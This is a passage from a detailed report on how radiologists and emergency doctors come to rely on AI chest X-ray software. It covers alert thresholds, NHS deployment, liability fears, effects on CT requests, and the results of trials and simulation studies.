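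Skill loss would be hard to notice in a radiology department because it would make the AI look more useful. Suppose the hypothetical senior radiologist's unaided score slipped from 85 correct readings to 80 over several years, while the score with AI stayed at 85.8. The measured benefit of the AI would rise from 0.8 readings to 5.8, although patients' readings would be no more accurate. The department would discover the loss only when the software failed, or when the AI misread a new kind of image and the radiologist could no longer catch the mistakes.

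Goldsmith-Pinkham observed that radiologists reading CT scans increasingly accepted the AI's positive results, which could reflect well-founded trust or weaker checking. To find out which, a hospital would need to test radiologists on chest X-rays without AI before introducing it and at regular intervals afterwards, using new images of similar difficulty each time. It would also need to test radiologists at hospitals that hadn't yet introduced AI, since performance can change for other reasons, such as heavier workloads or reading more CT scans and fewer X-rays.

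## Hospital rules, workload and legal responsibility

Readers at two hospitals can rely very differently on the same chest X-ray software because managers choose the score at which it raises an alert, which staff may act on an alert, and how many X-rays each reader has to report. The law also influences reliance, because a reader may fear blame for overruling the AI or for following it.

### How rules change reliance

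The cut-off at which the software flags an X-ray can by itself make doctors look more or less trusting of the software. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays, 25 of which show cancer. With a low cut-off, the software flags 200 X-rays, including 20 of the cancers. With a high cut-off, it flags 50, including 16 of the cancers. A doctor who accepts every correct flag and half of the false ones would reject 45% of flags under the low cut-off (90 of 200) and 34% under the high one (17 of 50). The high cut-off also leaves nine cancers unflagged instead of five, which matters if the doctor searches unflagged X-rays less carefully.

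Hospitals consider more than accuracy when they choose the thresholds at which AI flags an X-ray. In their evaluation of chest AI in England, Ramsay and colleagues expected hospitals to adjust these thresholds early on to control demand for further scans. A hospital with a long CT queue may therefore show its readers fewer alerts than one with spare scanners.

Who may act on an AI alert matters because some staff are easier to mislead. In Gaube and colleagues' experiment, internal medicine and emergency physicians accepted inaccurate advice more often than radiologists did. If an emergency doctor can order a CT scan because of an AI mark, no radiologist has to agree first. Allowing only radiologists to act on alerts would prevent some of those errors, but at night it could also delay treatment for a patient whose alert was correct.

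Requiring readers to justify overriding the AI makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. A reader who reports 40 X-rays a day would disagree with the AI on about 12 of them at the LungIMPACT trial's disagreement rate of 30.3%. If each explanation takes a minute, that adds 12 minutes of work a day, which the reader could avoid by going along with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues proposed asking for reasons only for some disagreements on critical findings, which would take less time but is untested.

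Reading targets limit how much checking clinicians can do. At the Royal Surrey hospital in England, according to the Society of Radiographers' *How AI is revolutionising chest X-ray at the Royal Surrey*, four advanced radiographers report roughly 95% of about 40,000 chest X-rays a year. That is some 9,500 each, or 43 a day over 220 working days. One user of the software there said, "If it just slows me down, I'm not interested." A reader under that pressure will tend to choose the quicker response. That means agreeing when the AI has marked nothing, and perhaps dismissing a doubtful mark, especially if accepting it means a phone call and a referral. Heavy workloads could therefore increase over-reliance on negative results and under-reliance on positive ones.

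Training and feedback can correct both errors, but general information about accuracy may not be enough. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment still gave the AI's evidence too little weight after learning how accurate it was. Feedback on real patients would show clinicians when they had been right to disagree with the AI. But this feedback is slow for chest X-rays, because a missed cancer may take months to appear and may then be found in another department.

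### England's AI Diagnostic Fund

The AI Diagnostic Fund is the largest test so far of how English hospitals set these rules. NHS England launched the £21 million programme in July 2023 to bring AI tools for chest diagnostics to 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts, through 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues describe the first phase of the evaluation, from March to September 2024, in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. They studied 10 of the networks and six trusts in more depth. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and analysed 166 documents.

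The trusts had expected to sign contracts by November 2023. The three networks that the team studied most closely signed theirs in March, May and September 2024. Losing suppliers queried decisions and sometimes brought legal challenges. Each trust also had its own safety approvals and often its own image archive, so staff repeated work that a network might have done once. By June 2025, 43 of the 66 trusts were using the software. A year later, 64 were, and AI supported one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG.

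The networks chose only two of the sixteen suppliers that bid for the contracts in the study, but they set different rules for using the software. Seven networks planned to show AI results to radiologists and radiographers, one to radiologists only, and one to all clinical staff, including nurse practitioners. Some used the AI on every chest X-ray and others only on those from general practitioners or outpatient clinics. One network introduced a reporting code for a high suspicion of cancer, with a CT scan to follow within 72 hours.

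All the networks required a human reader to assess the X-ray before looking at the AI report. Suppliers' training sessions also taught that the reader's interpretation takes precedence over the AI's. Ramsay and colleagues record a further stipulation that the tools should not influence clinical decisions. Taken literally, this would rule out any reliance on the AI, since an AI that never changes a decision can't correct a missed cancer. A more workable reading is that the AI may prompt a second look, but the reader must be able to defend the final answer without it.

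Hospitals also found it hard to ensure that only trained staff used the AI. One site learned during a safety review that its imaging system didn't control access for individual users, so anyone who could open the X-rays might also see the AI result. The site decided to keep a log of trained diagnostic staff, but recognised that this would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people use the system and staff change more often.

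In eight networks, suppliers trained a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. The sessions covered the areas the AI marks, a bar showing the AI's confidence, and how to record agreement with the AI. Some staff told the evaluators that they had wanted more demonstrations and practice cases, and some still lacked confidence afterwards. Practice cases would be a good way to show readers the AI's typical mistakes, such as marking skin folds as pneumothorax.

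Before the software went live, some staff were keen to use it, while others worried that it would miss disease, replace jobs or lead to litigation. Senior clinicians in particular asked who would be accountable if a condition was missed, and the training didn't make this clear. There were few interviewees, and most were involved in the project, so the interviews may have missed clinicians with less favourable views.

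Staff viewed the AI more favourably once they had used it. The Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports that in the second phase, staff generally valued the tools as a source of reassurance and a second pair of eyes. This reassurance is useful if the AI's agreement is good evidence that the reader is right, but risky if readers stop looking sooner because they expect the AI to catch what they miss. Staff opinions aren't enough to tell which is happening. Both staff and patients said that any AI working without a human reader would need strong monitoring.

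Many trusts couldn't provide that monitoring even for software that only advised. The evaluators were surprised by how poorly equipped trusts were to measure the AI's effects, and noted that sites had apparently been chosen for funding without considering this. Where they could measure it, the AI prioritised about 90% of the X-rays with a high suspicion of cancer. Other results varied between trusts, perhaps because of differences in backlogs and staffing. The AI appeared to lower costs overall, but the health gain was negligible and the cost data had gaps. When one supplier went bankrupt, the trust using its software had to stop, and any readers who depended on it would have had to go back to searching every image unaided at short notice.

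The fund could have shown which local rules produce appropriate reliance, because hospitals applied different rules to software from the same two suppliers. That would have required recording each reader's first answer, the AI's answer and the final report. Ramsay and colleagues recommend following up cases where the reader and the AI disagree, but say these data are hard to collect in live use. Many trusts were also changing reporting codes, computer systems or staffing at the same time, and some backlogs had started to shrink before trusts started using the AI.

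### A second reading within 30 minutes

Health Imaging's *AI implementation improves when radiology staff concerns are considered* describes a London healthcare institution that gave AI alerts a stronger role. When the AI marked a chest X-ray as suspicious, the radiographer asked for a second reading, due within 30 minutes of the alert. If the reader also found the X-ray suspicious, the radiographer contacted the CT department and tried to book a same-day scan. The department kept some CT appointments free for these patients.

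This arrangement could raise or lower reliance on the AI. The reader has half an hour to respond to an image they know the AI has flagged, so they judge a suspected finding instead of searching an unmarked X-ray. An available CT appointment makes it easier to agree. But every false alert interrupts a busy reader, who may start to dismiss alerts quickly if most of them are false.

Togher, Dean and colleagues (2024) surveyed the radiology staff before the AI arrived, then one month and seven months afterwards. Of 195 staff, 45 answered the first survey, 29 the second and 53 the third. At first, about half of the respondents expected the AI to save time for the department and the patient. One month after the launch, about half instead named faster follow-up care for patients as a benefit. Staff worried about job roles early on and later became frustrated with technical problems. By seven months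 they viewed the software more favourably, although they still complained about the logistics.

Response rates were between 15% and 27%, so the apparent change in attitudes may reflect who chose to answer each time. The respondents also included administrative staff, who don't interpret X-rays. The surveys show that staff can come to like a system that doesn't speed up their own work, because they see patients benefit. The surveys don't measure how often the second reader agreed with the AI, or whether that reader would have been suspicious without the alert.

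### How reliance changed over several years

The best field evidence on how reliance on AI changes over time comes from CT scans for blood clots in the lungs, not chest X-rays. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis studied 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a large US academic health system, which introduced the AI at its eight sites between August 2019 and July 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert, with a heat map over the key image. Otherwise the scan kept its place in the queue and got a grey mark.

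Over the whole period of AI use, radiologists diagnosed a clot on 84% of the scans the AI flagged. They rejected nearly 30% of the flags at first and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They diagnosed a clot on only 2% to 3% of unflagged scans throughout, so almost all of the change in their agreement with the AI was on flagged scans.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
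|---|---|---|
| Scans | 54,150 | 62,915 |
| Radiologists | 309 | 187 |
| Scans per radiologist per month, mean | 5.3 | 10.4 |
| Scans per radiologist per month, median | 3.2 | 5.4 |
| Scans requested by the emergency department | 56% | 75% |
| Average time from request to diagnosis, hours | 3.57 | 3.72 |
| Scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot | 10.1% | 10.3% |

The researchers can't say why radiologists became more accepting. Radiologists may have learned from their patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right. Repeat scans offer a little support for this. Among patients whose flag a radiologist had rejected and who had another scan within 30 days, both the radiologist and the AI found a clot the second time in 31%, so some of the rejections may have been mistakes. However, judging by the published percentages, this group contained only about 26 patients. Doctors also presumably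 rescanned the patients who worried them most, and a new clot can form within a month.

Better software could produce the same trend without any change in the radiologists, because an update that reduced false alarms would have left them fewer flags to reject. The researchers say that the developer improved the interface and connected it more closely with the image viewer, but kept the core functions the same. They don't report how many flags were false each year. The patients may have changed too. The three largest sites introduced the AI in August and September 2019, so their first year with it included the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

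Habit is the more worrying explanation. Radiologists who have seen many correct flags may stop checking them, which would be automation bias. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from around 20% in the first year to zero later, but this is weaker evidence of habit than it seems. A radiologist who reads 5.4 of these scans a month would see only about seven flags a year. Even if they judged each flag on its merits and rejected 12% on average, they would have about a 40% chance of rejecting none in a year.

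In the first year, the 5% of radiologists who disagreed with the AI most often did so at rates above about 65%. That cutoff fell to 30% by year two, then rose to around 50% by year five. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have deferred to the AI too much for a while and then returned to judging more independently. Small numbers of flags could also produce swings of this size.

The AI developer's logs record when a radiologist moved the pointer over the AI's key image. They don't show who checked carefully, because a radiologist can also check an alert by studying the original scan without touching the AI's image. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they moved the pointer over the key image. The group that did so for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of positive results. The groups that did so least often (8%) and most often (45%) each accepted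 81%. The researchers think the 8% group ignored the alerts, while the 45% group examined them and found reasons to reject some.

The final possibility is that radiologists had less time to question the AI's flags. The near-doubling of monthly volume is weak evidence for this, because 10.4 scans a month is only about one every three days, and radiologists read many other kinds of scan. The increase also compares the years before and after the AI arrived, so it doesn't show that workload rose between the first and second years of use, when rejections fell. It may reflect changes in staffing. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of flags on day shifts and 15.4% on night shifts, which would fit greater deference when fewer colleagues are around, but the differences between shifts could be due to chance. The time from request to diagnosis includes the patient's wait for the scanner, so it doesn't show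 whether radiologists had less time either.

These explanations can all be partly true. Suppose 15 of every 100 flags are false. Radiologists who reject 30 of the 100 must be rejecting at least 15 correct ones, so they are under-relying on the AI. If they later reject only 12, they must be accepting at least three false ones, which is over-reliance, but most of the change could still be an improvement. Separating the improvement from the over-reliance would require an independent diagnosis for a sample of the flagged scans from each year.

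The same software rules might produce a slower or less complete shift on chest X-rays. On CT, a radiologist can usually confirm a correctly flagged clot by tracing it through neighbouring slices, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may stay ambiguous however long the reader looks at it.

### Blame for ignoring the AI

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also mention that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with AI alerts to reduce missed diagnoses and potential liability. An alert can leave a record, so if a radiologist dismisses a marked nodule and the patient turns out to have lung cancer, the patient's lawyer can show the mark in court. Accepting a false mark usually leads to an unnecessary scan, which is less likely to end in a lawsuit. Fear of being sued should therefore push radiologists to accept positive results, even when they think the AI is probably wrong.

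A mock-jury experiment suggests that the fear is reasonable. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a fictional patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient when they read that an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 56% when the radiologist had not used AI. In the cancer case, the figures were 79% and 65%.

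The radiologist gained little protection when the AI had also missed the disease. About 50% of participants sided with the patient in the brain-bleed case and 64% in the cancer case, and neither figure differed clearly from the result without AI. Telling participants about the AI's errors helped the radiologist more. When they also read that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 73% to 49%. The fall in the cancer case was smaller and could have been due to chance.

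The mock jurors in the experiment decided alone after reading a short description, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. Negligence claims that reach trial in England are almost always heard by a judge without a jury. The experiment covered only missed disease, so it doesn't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alert and harmed a healthy patient. It still gives hospitals a reason to record how often their alerts are false, because a radiologist who can show that most alerts at the hospital's cut-off are wrong has a better defence for dismissing one, and less reason to accept it out of fear of liability.

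### Blame for following the AI

The opposite fear is that the reader will take the blame for the software's mistakes. Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, a University of York white paper, argue that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing liability as a heat sink draws heat away from an electronic component. Developers and managers decide how the AI works and where to use it, then have a clinician approve its output. If the patient is harmed, liability falls on the clinician, who had no control over the earlier decisions.

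Lawton and colleagues expect clinicians who feel burdened in this way to stop using the AI, a response they call the "off switch". With chest X-rays, that would be extreme under-reliance. They recommend preserving clinicians' autonomy and considering systems that present relevant information without recommending a decision.

In simulated consultations, NHS clinicians met actors playing patients and decided whether to start insulin for diabetes or advise a caesarean section. Each clinician held three consultations, using three of six versions of a simulated AI that varied in how much information and direction they gave. Clinicians and actors agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened, and both groups worried about what to do when the clinician and the AI disagreed. Other clinicians then reviewed transcripts to judge whether the decisions were appropriate, similar to how English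 courts compare a doctor's conduct with that of responsible peers.

The study didn't include radiology, and its funder, the MPS Foundation, belongs to an organisation that protects doctors against legal claims. The paper describes highlighting suspicious areas on a chest X-ray as one of the more successful uses of AI. The reader still makes the diagnosis when software only marks an area, so the argument applies more strongly to software that drafts the report, where a radiologist who signs dozens of drafts a day is formally responsible for every sentence.

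Fear of contradicting a recorded alert seems to encourage doctors to accept the AI result once it is on screen. Fear of being blamed for the AI's errors can affect them earlier, when they decide whether to open the result or use the system at all. Legal fears could therefore lead some doctors in a hospital to avoid the AI and others to accept nearly every alert. The hospital's average rate of agreement with the AI would not reveal either problem. No study has yet measured these effects among doctors reading chest X-rays with real AI results.

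### Official guidance and local checks

According to the York paper, NHS England, regulators and the World Health Organization endorse AI that supports clinicians' decisions over AI that replaces clinicians. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk AI to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override its output, although these rules don't yet apply to medical devices. Healthcare Today's *NHS doctor-led blueprint for AI use in healthcare issues safe adoption* (2026) reports that an independent commission led by NHS doctors published proposals in September for regulating AI in healthcare.

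A human decision-maker protects patients only if they have the time and authority to disagree with the AI. If a hospital formally keeps a radiologist in charge but sets a reading target that leaves a few seconds per image, the radiologist is responsible for the decision but has little chance to check the AI's analysis. The hospital can make checking more realistic by lowering the target for flagged X-rays, or by letting readers refer difficult disagreements to a colleague without penalty.

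Before clinicians start using the AI, a hospital can run it in the background and compare its results with reports written without it. Some English trusts did this, and *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach in several centres for software that identifies normal X-rays. Such a silent trial can reveal errors the AI makes at that hospital and help the hospital choose a cut-off, but it can't show how readers will react to the results.

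Once a hospital starts using the AI, it needs a record of what readers thought before they saw the AI result. The English rule that readers assess the X-ray first makes this possible, provided the system time-stamps that assessment and doesn't overwrite it with the final report. Managers could then count how often readers changed their assessment after seeing the AI result and, where a later CT scan settled the diagnosis, check whether they were right to. Managers would also have to decide whether lawyers and employers may use the record, because readers who expect it to appear in court may write vaguer first assessments.

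Reviewing only the X-rays on which the reader and the AI disagree would miss errors that both make. To find those, a hospital has to recheck some X-rays on which both found nothing. A department with 40,000 chest X-rays a year could have a second radiologist reread a random 400 of them without seeing the report or the AI result. This would add one or two readings per working day. If both had missed a finding on one X-ray in 200, the sample would include only about two such X-rays, so the department would need several years of results, or a pooled sample from several hospitals, to detect a rise in the rate.

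## Effects on further tests and treatment

A doctor who changes a reading after seeing the AI result may then order a CT scan, admit the patient, prescribe drugs or insert a chest drain (a tube that lets trapped air or fluid out of the chest). The doctor may also send home a patient they would otherwise have kept in hospital, or make no change to the treatment they had planned.

### From reading to decision

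Doctors rarely wait until they are certain. They act once a disease is likely enough for the expected benefit of acting to outweigh the expected harm. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, treatment is worthwhile when:

p × benefit to a patient with the disease > (1 − p) × harm to a patient without it

Rearranging this gives a threshold:

p > harm / (harm + benefit)

Suppose antibiotics do four times as much good for a patient with pneumonia as they do harm to a patient without it. Prescribing them is then worthwhile when the probability of pneumonia is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. If an AI mark raises a doctor's estimate from 10% to 30%, the doctor will now prescribe antibiotics. A rise from 40% to 60% is just as large but doesn't change the decision, because the doctor would have prescribed them anyway.

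How sure a doctor needs to be depends on the decision. A CT scan does little direct harm, so a small rise in suspicion can be enough to justify one. A chest drain can cause pain, bleeding and infection, so a doctor should be much surer before inserting one in a stable patient. If the patient is collapsing, waiting may be fatal, so the doctor can act with less certainty. The same AI mark might therefore lead to a scan for one patient, a drain for another and no change for a third.

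Doctors also need a rule for when they and the AI disagree. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* compared one emergency physician with a commercial program, using CT as the reference standard. The program added most for pneumothorax, nodules and rib fractures, while the physician more often found partial lung collapse, fluid in the lungs and hazy opacities that the program missed. In a simulation, acting on a finding reported by either one caught more disease but caused more false alarms than acting only when both reported it.

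### Needless care and missed disease

Even a correct AI finding, which would count as a success in a reader study, can lead to needless care. A doctor who overlooks a small pneumothorax may send the patient home, where it heals without treatment. If the AI marks it, the doctor may instead admit the patient or insert a drain. A nodule may be real but harmless, and confirming that can take a CT scan, sometimes followed by repeat scans over months. The AI may also correctly mark an infection scar in a patient whose breathlessness comes from heart failure.

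*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports on the LungIMPACT trial of X-rays requested by general practitioners. Expert reviewers reread 26,505 X-rays on which the AI and the original report had disagreed about at least one finding. They recommended a CT scan for a nodule in 559 cases, and doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 52 of those. The X-ray alone couldn't show which nodules were harmless, so the other 507 recommendations weren't mistakes.

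The experts found nothing that needed action on 21,511 of the reviewed X-rays. The paper reports that 23.9% of disagreements had an actionable finding, but that figure appears to include 1,756 disagreements that nobody reviewed. Among those the experts reviewed, the share was 18.8%. The experts also rejected 447 of the AI's pneumothorax alerts. Readers in the trial said they dismissed most false alarms quickly, so a false alarm often takes a few seconds of a radiologist's time. It may lead to a CT scan if the person who sees it is less sure of their own reading.

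Missed disease can instead do harm by ending the search for a diagnosis too early. If the AI marks nothing, a doctor may stop considering pneumothorax and send a breathless patient home or treat them for something else. Shin and colleagues found that the AI saved radiologists time on unmarked X-rays. They also found that reading time rose more steeply with the AI's abnormality score when radiologists could see the score, which suggests that they used it to decide how closely to look.

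High accuracy figures for negative AI results can encourage this. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes an emergency department sample in which 99.7% of the AI's negative results for pneumothorax were correct. The AI missed one of the four pneumothorax cases among the 346 X-rays. Because there were so few cases, a program that never flagged anything would have been right 98.8% of the time.

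Among the 558 LungIMPACT patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the wait depended heavily on what the first X-ray report contained.

| Radiology report | AI result | Patients with lung cancer | Median days to CT | Median days to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 8 | 38 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 15 | 50 |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 46 | 106 |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 72 | 177 |

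Patients with an abnormal report moved to the next step fairly quickly, and those with a normal report waited much longer, even when the AI disagreed with the report. Some of the 53 patients in the third row may have lost time through under-reliance, because a reader wrongly dismissed the AI's finding.

However, the AI's finding may have had nothing to do with the cancer, since "abnormal" meant any abnormality. Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which the reader had definitely made an error. Some of the cancers in the bottom row were probably invisible on the X-ray. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says X-rays detect only four out of five lung cancers. Readers could see the AI result while writing their reports, so a blank result may have contributed to some of the 33 normal reports, but the trial didn't record what readers would have written without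 the AI.

### Intended CT requests in Türkiye

Much of the evidence on how AI affects further testing comes from simulations, in which doctors say what they would do. For *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca surveyed 231 emergency physicians across Türkiye online in April 2026, expecting AI to reduce unnecessary CT scans.

Each physician assessed 20 chest X-rays in random order, with the patient's age and main symptoms. Ten X-rays showed a pneumothorax, five large and five subtle. A CT scan had established every patient's diagnosis. The physicians first said whether they thought a pneumothorax was present. They then saw the AI output for the same image and said whether they would order a chest CT. The software marked any pneumothorax it detected with a coloured box and a score, and otherwise left the image unmarked.

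Intended CT requests rose from 8.1% to 26.7% of responses. On X-rays with a pneumothorax they rose from 9.0% to 40.6%, and on X-rays without one from 7.1% to 12.8%. The table breaks down the overall result by professional title and then by time in practice.

| Physicians | Number | CT intended before AI | CT intended after AI | Rise, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General practitioners | 119 | 8.0% | 30.2% | 22.2 |
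| Emergency medicine residents | 59 | 9.0% | 21.8% | 12.8 |
| Emergency medicine specialists | 53 | 7.1% | 24.2% | 17.2 |
| Recent graduates | 99 | 9.2% | 34.4% | 25.3 |
| 1–3 years in practice | 41 | 10.9% | 25.1% | 14.3 |
| 4–10 years | 52 | 5.9% | 18.7% | 12.8 |
| More than 10 years | 39 | 5.1% | 19.4% | 14.2 |

These rises greatly overstate how often the AI led a physician to request a scan, because the questions before and after physicians saw its analysis were different. The first question offered three answers: a pneumothorax was present, it was absent, or the physician was unsure and would order a CT. Only the third counted as a CT request, so a physician who recognised a pneumothorax and planned a CT to measure it was counted as not wanting a CT. The researchers then asked every physician directly about CT, and counted a request even when the physician said they would have ordered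 the scan anyway.

In the published counts, 777 responses to X-rays with a pneumothorax changed from no CT to CT. In 541 of these (70%), the physician had already said that a pneumothorax was present. For large pneumothoraces, this was true of 300 of the 325 changed responses. The AI may have prompted some of these requests, but nobody had asked those physicians about CT beforehand.

The results are more informative for physicians who initially saw no pneumothorax, which happened 339 times on the subtle cases. In 211 of those instances (62%), they asked for a CT after seeing the AI's mark. These changes of mind were useful because all the patients had a pneumothorax.

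The researchers also report that physicians "captured" 85.0% of subtle cases with AI, up from 54.8% without it. They counted a case as captured if the physician had recognised the pneumothorax at first or asked for a CT afterwards, so the figure could only rise. Of the 349 extra captures, 138 came from physicians who were unsure and already wanted a CT before seeing the AI result. Without those, the gain falls from 30 percentage points to 18.

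The same problem makes the differences between groups hard to interpret. For large pneumothoraces, general practitioners' intended CT requests rose by 36.6 points and specialists' by 19.2. Most physicians had recognised these cases without help, so general practitioners may simply be more likely to want a scan to confirm an obvious pneumothorax. For subtle cases, where the AI could help more, specialists' requests rose slightly more than general practitioners', by 42.6 points compared with 36.1.

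The two responses also contradicted each other in 1,395 of the 4,620 pairs (30.2%), as when a physician reported a pneumothorax and then said that the AI had made them drop the CT. No option let physicians say that the AI had persuaded them to order a scan. Physicians it had persuaded had to choose between wanting a CT "despite the AI" and having planned one anyway.

When Cırıl and colleagues excluded the inconsistent pairs, intended requests rose by only 5.1 points, from 11.5% to 16.7%. The rise was 18.6 points for subtle pneumothorax, while the 0.3-point rise for X-rays without a pneumothorax could easily be due to chance. The 5.1-point figure may not be the true effect either, because some of the excluded pairs may have been real changes of mind that the options recorded badly.

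The experiment also can't show what happens when the AI is wrong, because every AI output was correct, and a physician who followed the AI blindly would have looked ideal. Half of the X-rays showed a pneumothorax, so good advice should have increased CT requests. In an emergency department where only 1% of X-rays show one, software that wrongly marked 3% of the others would raise about 30 false alerts for every 10 patients with the condition. Physicians who ordered a CT after each alert would scan far more people without a pneumothorax than with one.

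At the end of the survey, 80.5% of the physicians said that AI could reduce unnecessary chest CT scans, although their own answers had just shifted toward more scans. Hospitals therefore shouldn't rely on their doctors' predictions when planning scanner capacity.

### Management decisions in simulated emergencies

In *Evaluating the impact of AI assistance on decision-making*, Lyell, Dinh and colleagues (2025) describe an Australian experiment that scored doctors' plans as well as their diagnoses. They gave 200 emergency doctors 18 simulated cases each, with and without AI. The cases came from a bank of 49 based on the specialty's training curriculum and included heart failure, pneumonia, injuries, tube placement and normal X-rays.

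The Medical Republic reports that AI raised diagnostic accuracy by 5.9% and improved management decisions by 3.2%. Senior resident medical officers, who are hospital doctors still in training, gained most. Their diagnostic accuracy rose by 11.8%, equivalent to one fewer misdiagnosis for every nine patients.

The threshold model would predict a smaller gain in management than in diagnosis, since some corrected diagnoses don't change the plan. A patient with dangerously low oxygen needs admission whether the cause is pneumonia or heart failure. The averages also combine decisions the AI improved with others it made worse. Cırıl and colleagues, who cite the experiment, note that the AI's effect "was not always directed correctly". The research centre that funded the experiment partners with Harrison.ai, which makes the software.

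An earlier experiment found that better readings led to few changes in plans. Kim, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of deep learning-based assistive technology use on chest radiograph interpretation*, asked seven emergency physicians at a South Korean hospital to assess 388 of its past patients. The physicians had each patient's main complaint, vital signs and laboratory results, and earlier X-rays where available. They recorded a reading and a decision for each patient, first without AI and then with the AI's heat map and scores. For the decision, they either reported having a clear impression of what should happen to the patient next or chose between discharge, further outpatient tests and admission.

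With AI, the accuracy of readings rose from 70.7% to 76.4%, but only 126 of the 2,716 decisions (4.6%) changed. Physicians may already have known what many patients needed from laboratory results and vital signs. In 48 of the 126 changes, a physician who had been unsure formed a clear impression.

Physicians with less than two years' experience changed their decisions more often. Their decisions with and without AI agreed with a kappa of 0.86, compared with 0.96 for the more experienced physicians, although one of the four inexperienced physicians was as consistent as the experienced group. This suggests that the AI influenced the less experienced physicians more, but not that their patients would have benefited, because Kim and colleagues didn't score the decisions as right or wrong. A physician who became clear about a mistaken diagnosis counted the same as one who became clear about a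 correct one.

### Systematically biased advice

An AI can make the same error for a whole group of patients. For example, if doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, a program trained on their records may underestimate women's risk. Clinicians who trusted that program would leave more women untreated.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the effect of such bias in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), two years before their experiment on withheld predictions. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were in each case. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions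 with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

For some patients, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model. University of Michigan IHPI's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Another was biased to predict heart failure in overweight people. According to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023), its explanation highlighted body fat, which should have warned clinicians that the prediction was unsound.

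The table gives the accuracy figures from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| AI predictions shown | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | 63.9% |

The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, nearly four times as much as the standard predictions raised it. If these figures were exact, AI predictions without explanations would lower overall accuracy once bias affected more than about a fifth of patients. Explanations recovered 2.2 of the lost points, a difference that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that an AI could be systematically biased by patient characteristics, so many may not have recognised highlighted body fat as a sign of bias.

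The clinicians also chose treatments, and the accuracy of those choices is a secondary outcome in the study's registration, reproduced in trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* (2023). Diagnostic accuracy can't be used to measure treatment accuracy, because a clinician who is unsure of the diagnosis may treat both pneumonia and heart failure. The team's 2025 experiment is better evidence on treatment, since its clinicians chose the correct treatment less often when shown wrong AI predictions than when working without AI.

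### Trials with real patients

A randomised trial in South Korea by Hwang and colleagues recorded what happened to 3,576 emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms, whereas simulations can only record what doctors say they would do. Trainee radiologists interpreted the patients' chest X-rays with or without AI. According to *The use of Artificial Intelligence in ECG and CXR Interpretation* (Cohn, 2026), an appraisal for emergency physicians at Washington University, AI did not improve the use of CT scans or antibiotics, shorten the stay in the emergency department or reduce return visits within 30 days.

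The trainees' readings had barely changed. Their sensitivity for acute chest disease was 67.2% with AI and 66.0% without it, and they raised false alarms for 19.3% and 18.5% of patients without disease, respectively. The AI alone had a sensitivity of 95.3% but wrongly flagged 61.7% of patients without disease. If the trainees had adopted its answers, both their sensitivity and their false alarms would have risen steeply.

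The trainees had good reason to discount the alerts. Based on these figures, an alert multiplied the odds of disease by only about 1.5, which would rarely be enough to change a decision. An unmarked X-ray was much stronger evidence, since it cut the odds to about an eighth. The trial therefore shows that this AI, at this cut-off, didn't improve care, but not whether patients' treatment would change if an AI substantially altered how their X-rays were read.

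In the LungIMPACT trial, moving suspicious X-rays up the queue sped up reports but not treatment. The median time to lung cancer treatment was 76 days with prioritisation and 72.5 days without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cancer stage at diagnosis didn't differ significantly either.

Slightly more patients had a CT scan within 14 days when prioritisation was on (3.4% versus 3.0%, calculated from the published counts). Faster reports may have meant that a few scans took place within 14 days instead of later. The researchers compared waiting times, not the number of scans, so this is only weak evidence that prioritisation affected testing.

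Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, told UCLH that the delay comes after the report, in telling the patient, booking the CT scan, finding a clinic appointment and holding the specialists' meeting. England's lung cancer pathway calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Across more than 93,000 X-rays, the hospitals performed 477 CT scans within 72 hours, 172 of them on the same day.

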